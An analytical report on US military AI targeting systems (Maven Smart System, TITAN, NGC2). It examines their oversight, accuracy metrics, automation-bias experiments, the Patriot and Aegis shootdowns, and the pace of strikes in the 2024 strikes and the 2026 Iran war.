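Most of the evidence on TITAN and NGC2 comes from the Army and its contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined the wider effort that both are supposed to serve, a Pentagon plan called CJADC2 to connect the services' systems. In its April 2025 report, *Defense Command and Control*, GAO said the Pentagon had been trying to define the plan since 2019 but still had no framework to guide investment or track progress toward its goals. Meanwhile, the services and other defense organizations had built their own ways of combining data. GAO recommended measurable goals because nobody could judge the effort's progress without them.

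In the howitzer mission at Ivy Sting 4, the Marines found the target and the Army fired at it, which is a small example of what the Pentagon wants. A measurable goal would specify how often such a handoff must work and how long it may take. One successful mission is a useful start, but it doesn't show how reliable or fast these handoffs would usually be.

In the published accounts of Capstone 6, TITAN sent its targets through Anduril's Lattice, and neither the Army nor the contractors explained how TITAN, Lattice or NGC2 exchanges targets with MSS. Palantir builds MSS, leads the work on TITAN and supplies software for NGC2, which ought to make it easier to connect the three. The Army wants NGC2 to serve every level from the individual soldier to the corps, and at least one corps headquarters already depends on MSS. If the systems do not exchange targets automatically, someone at corps headquarters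 will have to copy coordinates from one screen to another, a task MSS was supposed to eliminate.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions. The list of Army programs in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for TITAN or NGC2. The omission of NGC2 is unsurprising, because the 4th Division first fired with it in the last month of that fiscal year. TITAN had been with an operational unit since December 2024, and the Army ordered production models a year after the period the report covers.

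In fiscal year 2024, the Army staged cyberattacks on its existing command-post software. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* concluded that the software could survive such attacks if trained defenders used it with the right tools. The details are classified, but this independent finding is public. DOT&E's 2025 annual report has no similar finding on NGC2. Later editions may be harder to find because the Pentagon removed public links to the annual reports in 2026, although POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still online in August.

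GAO reported on NGC2 in August 2026, three weeks after the Army declared the system ready to expand. The Army had a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. But according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army had no detailed schedule or full cost estimate, which raised the risk that some units would not get the system in time. MeriTalk reported that the Army had requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026.

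The Army has started expanding NGC2 anyway. In September, III Armored Corps at Fort Hood, Texas, began replacing its older network with a basic version of the system (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which oversees troops across the Pacific, hopes all its units will have NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2027. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Matt McFarlane, was asked in October whether they would, and said that the pace depended on resources and was "not in my job jar" (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Congress had not yet approved the funding.

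## Accuracy tests of the target-recognition software

The Army tested TITAN and NGC2 mainly to see whether target data reached the right unit, and it published no figures on how often their software recognized a target correctly. For Maven, the best-known accuracy figures come from Katrina Manson's reporting in early 2024. According to Bloomberg's podcast about that reporting, *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), people at the XVIII Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven was correct closer to 60 percent of the time. Experts told Manson that Maven's figure could drop as low as 30 percent in images with snow or cloud cover, or when the software was searching for a new type of object.

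### Where the 60 and 84 percent come from

Manson attributed the drop to the US military's imagery, much of which comes from the Middle East. A recognition model learns from labeled pictures, and if most of them show tanks on sand under a clear sky, it may not recognize a tank half buried in Ukrainian snow. The podcast does not specify the terrain or weather for the 60 and 84 percent figures, the number of images, or whether the soldiers and the software were tested on the same ones.

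Later accounts have changed the figures in small ways. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, widened the task from tanks to "objects." Military Times did the same in March 2026 and attributed the lowest figure to "Pentagon data," although on the podcast it came from unnamed experts. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that accuracy could fall below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* attributes that version to US officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The desert version is hard to reconcile with training data that came largely from deserts, although a sandstorm could hide a tank. The snow version is better supported because Manson herself explained the problem on the program it comes from.

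Camouflage also makes targets harder to recognize. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting there detects less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing different software, but Maven would face the same difficulty against an army that hides its vehicles.

The 2024 figures are now dated. If the corps has kept to its schedule of retesting algorithms every 90 days, it has done so about ten times since Manson reported them. More recent official claims are more favorable but vaguer. NGA says Maven has already helped commands with objectives that include improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance." NGA gives no scores, so this could mean that the models have matched human analysts or only that they have moved closer. CSIS writes that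 the performance of MSS has "improved dramatically" since the Scarlet Dragon results, but it is referring to the whole platform, which could become much faster without getting any better at recognizing tanks.

Software that is less accurate than people can still find more targets by searching more images. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over 10,000 images, and analysts have time to study 1,000 of the images. Those images would contain about 100 tanks, so analysts who recognize 84 percent of them would find 84. Software that recognizes only 60 percent but searches every image would find 600. Mark Munsell, the NGA official responsible for the office that ran Maven, made this argument when he told Manson that scale was the biggest advantage, ahead of speed. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research center at West Point, likewise writes that algorithms can exceed people at identifying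 objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy." The argument is right about the number of tanks found, but it doesn't account for how many other objects the software would label as tanks.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Engineers use several measures because a recognition program can miss a launcher or flag something else as one.

Recall is the share of real launchers that the software flags. Precision is the share of its flags that mark real launchers. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects, such as timber trucks and buses, that it flags as launchers. Skylight's *Precision and Recall*, a guide to software that looks for fishing boats, gives the example of a person checking each flagged vessel. The flag is a true positive if the vessel appears to be fishing and a false positive if it doesn't. Developers often combine precision and recall into a single figure,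 the F1 score, which is low if either is low.

The the statement that the software "correctly identifies a tank 60 percent of the time" does not specify what the 60 percent is a share of. It sounds most like recall, which would mean that the software recognized 60 of every 100 tanks it was shown. It could also be precision, which would mean that 60 of every 100 tank labels were right. Or the testers may have pointed to vehicles that someone had already found and asked the software to name each one, so that it did not have to search for them.

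Even if the figure is recall, it does not measure false alarms. Two programs could each find 60 of the 100 tanks in an area, while one also flags ten tractors and the other flags 400. Both would have a recall of 60 percent, but the second would raise so many false alarms that an analyst would soon switch it off. The human figure of 84 percent has the same limitation, since the podcast does not say how often the soldiers mistook other objects for tanks.

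The distinction may also explain two conflicting accounts of Maven's first months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later got some use out of it, and during one raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong.

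An algorithm could have a recall of 80 percent, meaning it finds 80 percent of the objects in a video, and still have a precision below 50 percent, meaning more than half of its flags are wrong. The two accounts may also refer to different places and versions of the software.

### A worked example with 10,000 objects

The numbers in this example are all assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. None is a measurement of Maven.

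Software examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, of which 200 are missile launchers. Its recall is 84 percent, so it flags 168 of the launchers and misses 32. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent, so it also flags 490 of the other 9,800 objects. Of the 658 flags, 168 are correct, so the precision is about 26 percent.

With 49 other objects for every launcher, a 5 percent error rate on those objects produces more false alarms than the number of launchers the software finds. The overall share of correct answers does not show this. The software handles 9,478 of the 10,000 objects correctly, or about 95 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent.

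Precision also changes with how common launchers are, even when the software stays the same.

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 17 | 499 | 3 percent |
| 200 | 168 | 490 | 26 percent |
| 2,000 | 1,680 | 400 | 81 percent |

A test on a training range full of launchers could therefore show higher precision than the software would achieve in a province with only a few, even if the weather and terrain were identical.

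A human reviewer who checked all 658 flags, kept every real launcher and removed 90 percent of the errors would reject 441 of the 490 other objects and pass 49. The resulting list would have 217 entries, and more than one in five would be wrong. If the reviewer removed only half of the errors, 245 would remain, and most of the list would be wrong.

The assumption that the reviewer keeps every flagged launcher is also generous. If the reviewer recognized only 84 percent of them, about 141 of the original 200 would pass both checks. The reviewer might also have trouble with the blurred or snowy images that the software misidentified.

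One officer gave Manson an estimate of 80 targets an hour. At that rate, a single reviewer would need more than eight hours to check the 658 flags, compared with 125 hours to check all 10,000 objects. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell would finish the flags in about 40 minutes.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the software flag only objects with high confidence scores. Suppose this lowers the false-positive rate to 1 percent but also lowers recall to 60 percent. The software then flags 120 launchers and 98 other objects, so about 55 percent of its flags are correct, but it misses 80 launchers instead of 32. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the commander is more afraid of missing a launcher that later fires or of attacking a bus. Manson made a similar comparison on the podcast, saying that an algorithm that mistakes open water for a ship may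 only waste a weapon, while a mistake on land can kill civilians.

The confidence score is useful only if it tracks how often the software is right. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Military Times. "It was confidently wrong," said Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. An analyst who used those scores to decide which flags to recheck would have missed most of the errors.

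### Testers, labels and soldiers who switched algorithms off

Maven's early algorithms suffered from a shortage of labeled pictures. An expert who worked on testing them told Manson that the software was not very good at all, and that there was no collection of labeled images of tanks and weapons factories like the ones technology companies had of cats and traffic lights. Thousands of people then labeled military images by hand. NGA later announced plans to spend more than $700 million on labeling, probably over several years.

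Testers need labels too, because they can't score the software without knowing what is in each image. This makes it harder to check whether the software has met NGA's goal of exceeding human performance. If the labels come from analysts who misidentify some of the tanks, the software will lose points for correctly identifying the ones they got wrong. An exercise range avoids this problem because the organizers place the targets themselves.

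Probasco reports that the program hired MORSE, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test the algorithms continuously during the 90-day development cycles, but she does not publish any scores. MORSE's slides for a separate intelligence research program list its testing tools, which calculate metrics, generate reports automatically and help split data into training and test sets.

Dividing data badly between training and testing can make weak software look good. A drone may film the same tank for ten minutes and produce thousands of nearly identical frames. If developers train a model on half of these frames and test it on the other half, it can score very well by recognizing that tank on that road. A better test would use another tank in another country, preferably in different weather. Manson said that the algorithms perform far worse in places like Ukraine than in the Middle East. Such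 a test should reveal a drop of that kind before soldiers rely on the software.

NGA has also started a pilot program, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, to set a government standard for judging whether computer-vision models are robust and reliable. An accreditation would be most useful if it specified the conditions it covered. NGA might approve a model for finding tanks in dry, open country but not in snow, and MSS could warn users who applied it to images taken in other conditions.

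Pentagon policy calls for testing AI systems, but soldiers also judge the algorithms by using them. The Scarlet Dragon operators disabled some whose accuracy had dropped. Probasco treats this as "justified skepticism," in contrast to the early days, when one soldier dismissed the technology outright. Operators in Somalia had disconnected software that was of no use to them, while the later operators knew the algorithms well enough to tell when a useful one had become worse.

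Soldiers would notice extra false alarms sooner than extra missed targets. If the false-positive rate in the worked example doubled to 10 percent, the screen would show 980 wrong flags instead of 490, and operators would probably complain within the hour. If recall fell from 84 to 60 percent instead, the software would miss another 48 launchers, but the total number of flags would drop only from 658 to 610, which few people would notice during a busy shift. Regular tests on images with known contents can detect such a drop in recall, which is a good reason to keep professional testers even when the users are alert.

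Switching an algorithm off spares operators from dealing with its errors, but they then have to search the images themselves or leave most of them unsearched.

### Correct labels and unlawful targets

Even if the software recognized every object correctly, people would still have to make much of the targeting decision. A correctly labeled tank may belong to an ally, may already be wrecked, or may stand beside a hospital, where an attack could cause too much civilian harm to be lawful.

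A correct label is even less useful when the software detects people. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imaginary officer guarding a military camp with software that detects objects from the air, tracks them and rates the threat. The software detects people moving east of the camp. Closer pictures from another camera then allow the officer and the software to identify them as children playing. The first label was correct, so a higher score for recognizing people would not have protected them. The officer needed another view and enough time to wait for it. Waiting also has risks, because a camera shows armed people on a truck to the south.

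A label that was once correct can also be out of date. A satellite image may show a launcher that drove off an hour after the satellite passed. A building's use can change while its database entry stays the same, as reportedly happened with a school in Minab, Iran, that a missile struck in 2026.

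## Experiments on people who check machine output under time pressure

The worked example assumed that a human reviewer would remove either half or 90 percent of the software's false alarms. Researchers who study this kind of checking use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. This bias can lead an analyst to act on wrong advice, such as by confirming a launcher label on a bus, which is called an error of commission. It can also lead him to overlook a real launcher because the software put no box around it, which is called an error of omission.

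People can also trust software too little. A person with algorithm aversion prefers his own judgment even when he has evidence that the software is more reliable. An analyst with this bias might reject a correct label mainly because a program produced it.

### Identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give one person 3.6 seconds for each, about half the shorter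 of those limits.

In most rounds, the researchers then gave respondents a recommendation that they said came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and let them change their answer. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Respondents changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Respondents switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with more hidden features, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shorter deadline.

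Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it includes people who change a wrong answer to a right one. During practice, with no time limit, the average respondent identified 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to a recommendation.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. All rows of the table except the first cover the five easier rounds, in which a careful respondent could still see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer.

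| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper's main comparison uses the 3.9 percent figure, but its denominator includes rounds in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The 8.3 percent figure is closer to what a commander would want to know, though it still leaves out some of the harm that wrong advice can do. If a cadet began with the wrong answer and the AI gave the same one, he had no reason to switch, and the round did not count as automation bias. In a targeting cell, an analyst and a program could both mistake the same blurred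 truck for a launcher, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but this is doubtful. They write that they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and AI advice came in 44 percent of those rounds, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The cadets' results cover 516, so the comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept his answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Most of the reported rejections would then come from people who were right in the first place.

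The difference in accepting wrong advice is more solid, since it remains after the researchers adjust for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They think West Point's training explains it but acknowledge they cannot prove this. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed it.

Cadets were also almost twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Giving weight to testing is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing by relying on it. Soldiers who learn to trust tested software need the tests to have covered the conditions they work in.

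### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The best recent evidence that soldiers don't simply approve whatever a machine recommends comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution that reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in targeting and asked participants to make combat decisions with it. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm.

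*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Neither the essay nor the abstract gives the size of the gap, and Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

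The participants had military experience and the replica imitated a real system, so the result deserves more weight than a survey of civilians. But approval rates show which source people prefer, and are weak evidence of whether they catch its mistakes. Suppose participants approve 70 percent of officers' recommendations and 60 percent of the system's, but can't tell good ones from bad. They would show algorithm aversion and still approve 60 percent of the system's wrong recommendations.

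The effect of the extra detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations," which would be an improvement, but an explanation can also persuade someone to approve a bad target. Kahn and colleagues' cadet study cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. An explanation that points to a second image would give an analyst something to check, while a sentence about how the program reached its answer might only sound convincing.

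The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* found neither bias nor aversion. Adding AI-generated information to battlefield choices made no detectable difference, for better or worse, and participants seemed confident enough in what they could see for themselves. The researchers caution against concluding that such systems would have no effect in real combat. An MSS analyst often cannot look at the target directly and may have only the image that the software has already marked.

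### Shorter deadlines, better software and longer shifts

Horowitz and Kahn considered it well established that time limits make automation bias more likely, so they did not set out to test time pressure. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in pathology, the examination of tissue for signs of disease, that varied time pressure separately from other conditions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a deadline did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did make people rely more on the AI, and their errors became more severe.

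The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved their estimates toward the AI's. For example, someone who first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a sample are diseased, then sees the AI's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50, has moved halfway. Participants moved further on average under time pressure, which improves the estimate when the AI is right but worsens it when the AI is wrong.

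For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, moving further toward the AI's answer matters only if it changes the person's final answer. It matters more when the person is estimating a number. An officer who thinks about ten people are in a building, and whose software suggests two, might settle on six if he has time to think and four if he doesn't. Both figures are too low if his own estimate was right, but four might fall below the level at which a more senior officer has to approve the strike.

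In the same experiment, participants did markedly worse under time pressure without AI, but the drop was smaller with it. A rushed analyst may therefore do better with fairly accurate software than alone. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had little confidence in their own answers and changed them on an AI's advice. Among those who knew least about AI, about half of the changes corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 percent among those who knew most.

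More accurate software can also make people check less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program gets 200 of 1,000 labels wrong and alert reviewers catch 90 percent of the mistakes, leaving 20. A better program gets only 20 wrong, but the reviewers trust it and catch half, leaving ten. The better program still leaves fewer mistakes, but a commander who assumed that the reviewers were as alert as before would expect only two.

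None of these experiments varied the number of items a person had to review. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. One officer estimated a rate of 80 targets an hour for work with Maven, which would come to 640 in an eight-hour shift. Shereshevsky illustrates how quickly the workload could grow with a hypothetical case in which people working without AI identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while a system generates 50 a day. It is an open question whether someone who rejects bad advice in the first ten minutes would still do so in the seventh hour.

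### Patriot and Aegis

Military accidents offer evidence about trained crews in real danger, but without the controls of an experiment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide defensive missiles toward them. A crew can let the software identify and rank threats while a person orders each launch, much as staff use MSS. The crew can also let the software launch on its own unless someone stops it.

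During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Army guidance from the previous year had made the fully automatic mode the default, because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

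Patriot crews in Iraq faced a problem much like searching for a few launchers among thousands of trucks. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites a Defense Science Board task force, which counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot fired 11 times in the war, and two of those launches brought down allied aircraft. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but almost one in every five launches.

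After the loss of the Tornado, the Army introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control, but the F-18 was then shot down too. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed an attack on a track the system had misidentified. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

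Crews were only part of the problem, as the Defense Science Board also blamed Patriot's displays, software and procedures. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) attributes such accidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software, including a disconnect between Patriot's users and its contractors. If he is right, better training would have helped less than giving crews a way to get faults fixed, as the XVIII Airborne Corps did by seating engineers beside its soldiers.

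The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft that Aegis tracks, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty, and advised sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact when there was time. If time was short and the correct signal did not come, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

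This more skeptical approach had already failed to prevent a worse disaster than the Patriot shootdowns. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had received warnings of an attack.

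In the cadet study, Kahn and her co-authors treat the case as algorithm aversion and write that the crew rejected the system's output. But in the earlier comparison with Patriot, she and her colleagues at CSET write that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. If the sailors overlooked the correct reading rather than distrusting it, a clearer display might have helped them more than a lesson about trusting machines.

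The comparison shows how training and doctrine led two services to use similar technology differently. It cannot establish which approach is safer, because it is based on a handful of accidents 15 years apart, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita did not examine the separate effects of workload and time limits.

### Lawyers, commanders and enemies

Respondents in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The researchers needed that answer to measure whether people switched, but committing to it may also have made people less willing to follow the machine. An analyst using MSS usually sees the software's yellow box before forming a judgment. A command could copy the experiments by hiding the box on some images until the analyst has answered, then showing where the analyst and the software disagree. This would take longer, and the experiments did not test whether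 it reduces errors.

The participants also worked alone, while a targeting cell has analysts, a lawyer and an officer with authority to approve attacks. The lawyer may stop an attack after an analyst has confirmed a wrong label, or may assume that the analyst checked the label, as happened with the Chinese embassy. The lawyer's main question is whether the expected harm to people, such as those in a nearby apartment block, is excessive. That is much harder for researchers to score than whether an aircraft was friendly, because there is no answer key.

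Unlike survey respondents, soldiers in a trained cell can use the same algorithm for months and learn when it fails, as the Scarlet Dragon operators did. But they face an enemy who tries to cause errors. Georgia Tech (2026) gives the example of Igloo White, an American surveillance operation during the Vietnam War that Vietnamese decoys often misled. Researchers in the experiments made the advice wrong at random, whereas a decoy is designed to fool both the algorithm and the analyst.

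Commanders can also change how people check. A cadet lost nothing by rejecting a recommendation, but an officer who rejects many may have to explain why his cell is slower than another. Kahn and colleagues note in the cadet study that procedures could instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such procedures would make the same mistakes as a biased officer, and training him to be more skeptical would not help much. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

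The largest remaining gap in this research concerns errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not measure because respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Where commanders see only the software's top-ranked target, War on the Rocks (2026) proposes requiring systems to show alternative targets and uncertainty in some cases, even if that slows the decision.

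## Combat use from 2024 to the 2026 Iran war

### The strikes of February 2024

On 2 February 2024, US bombers and fighters attacked seven sites in Iraq and Syria, after Iran-backed militias killed three American service members in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), said Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called this the strongest known confirmation that the US military had used AI to identify targets that it then hit. Moore said Maven had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

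CENTCOM had tried the algorithms in exercises for a year and began using them in operations after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Moore said staff used them to help find possible targets, but not to verify targets or deploy weapons. In exercises late in 2023, the command also tried software that proposed an order of attack and the best weapon for each target, but it "frequently fell short" of human planners. MSS now includes a feature that recommends weapons, but the Pentagon has not published a test showing that it does better.

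Moore also said that a person checked every step that involved AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off," though she could judge this only from errors that someone had noticed.

One of the February strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

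The software may have had nothing to do with his death. Staff could have identified the car correctly and failed to see the man beside it. But if CENTCOM cannot tell which strikes began with a Maven detection, it cannot compare their error rate with that of other strikes. Its civilian-harm assessments would not help, because the hundreds that Airwars has reviewed did not examine the technology used to choose the target.

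### Ukraine and Venezuela

Maven's first major deployment came earlier, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An American commander called that war "our laboratory." According to Airwars, Ukrainian forces received a "basic" version of Maven to help them identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings, with mixed results.

The evidence that MSS was used in Venezuela is weaker. CSIS cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude through a Palantir system in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. The reports did not name the system, so it may not have been MSS.

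### Iran, from 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US called its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Revolutionary Guard headquarters, air defenses, missile sites, ships and submarines, according to Defense One (2026). Aviation A2Z's *US Bombers Strike Iran as Campaign Hits 2000 Targets* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, put the total at more than 2,000 after 100 hours. Later totals come from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The hourly rates in the table are simple averages of these rounded figures.

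| Time since the start | Targets struck | Average per hour since the start | Average per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 42 | 42 |
| 100 hours | over 2,000 | 20 | 13 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 19 | 19 |
| 29 days | over 11,000 | 16 | 13 |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | 14 | 9 |

The last row matches the figure Cameron Stanley cited in September. Some larger totals in the press include Israel's strikes. Officials counted more than 15,000 targets for the United States and Israel combined by day 14, and Israel seems to have struck more than half.

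The targeting decisions and the strikes happened at different times. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Staff who prepared 1,000 targets over six months would have finished five or six a day, leaving mainly a last check for the first day of the war. If one officer had instead made every decision during those 24 hours, the rate of 42 strikes an hour would have left 86 seconds for each target.

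CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, also says that US forces began with a long-standing target list. The pace of strikes then eased, probably because CENTCOM was saving long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. It rose again between days 7 and 10, when weaker Iranian air defenses let aircraft fly closer and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000. After that it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Cancian and Park think new targets probably also came more slowly once the original list ran out, because somebody had to identify each one, validate it and plan the attack.

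Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon had a similar start. Its military reported 1,600 targets on the first day and 280 on one day later that week, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). Attackers with a prepared target list can strike very quickly until they have used it up.

The later weeks in Iran are therefore better evidence of how fast a command using MSS can develop targets during a war, but they still do not measure that speed. Some targets struck in week four could have been on the original list, and staff may have approved others that aircraft had not yet reached.

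None of these figures shows whether the Army has reached its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Airwars wrote in March 2026 that Maven could already make that many, but its source was a speech in which Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth described that rate as a goal of Army leaders.

### Testing the tenfold claim

The CSIS explainer on MSS opens with the claim that the first day's 1,000 targets were "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era," but gives no source or baseline. Taken literally, the claim means the United States could strike at most about 100 targets in a day before MSS.

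The opening of the 1991 Gulf War exceeded that. Deptula, who helped plan the campaign and later ran air operations over Afghanistan, counted 152 separate targets in the first day's attack plan, besides Iraqi army units. One target, such as an airfield, can contain many aim points, including runways, shelters and fuel tanks. In *Planning and Executing the Desert Storm Air Campaign*, Deptula puts the number of aim points struck in the first 24 hours at over a thousand.

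The counts for the 2003 invasion of Iraq are less clear. On 21 March, General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that US forces would hit "several hundred targets" over the coming hours, according to *Shock and Awe Begins* (2003). The figure of up to 1,500 bombs and missiles in DW's *Baghdad Feels the Power of 'Shock and Awe'* (2003) was also a plan. U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003) reports that aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties (single flights by one aircraft) on 21 March. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* (2003) mentions about 1,400 aim points in "preparatory attacks," but dates them to 19 March, two days before the Air Force says the air campaign began.

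| Opening of the war | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 152 | Targets in the coalition's plan, besides army units | Deptula |
| 1991 | over 1,000 | Aim points struck | Deptula |
| 2003 | several hundred | Targets the US planned to hit | *Shock and Awe Begins* |
| 2003 | nearly 1,000 | Strike sorties flown | U.S. Air Force |
| 2003 | about 1,400 | Aim points in preparatory attacks | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
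| 2026 | over 1,000 | Targets struck by US forces | Defense One |

On the first day in Iran, US forces struck about six and a half times as many targets as the 152 of 1991, and perhaps two to four times as many as the plan for 2003. Including the 750 targets that CSIS says Israel struck that day would raise the ratio with 1991 above eleven, but the claim is about American forces using MSS.

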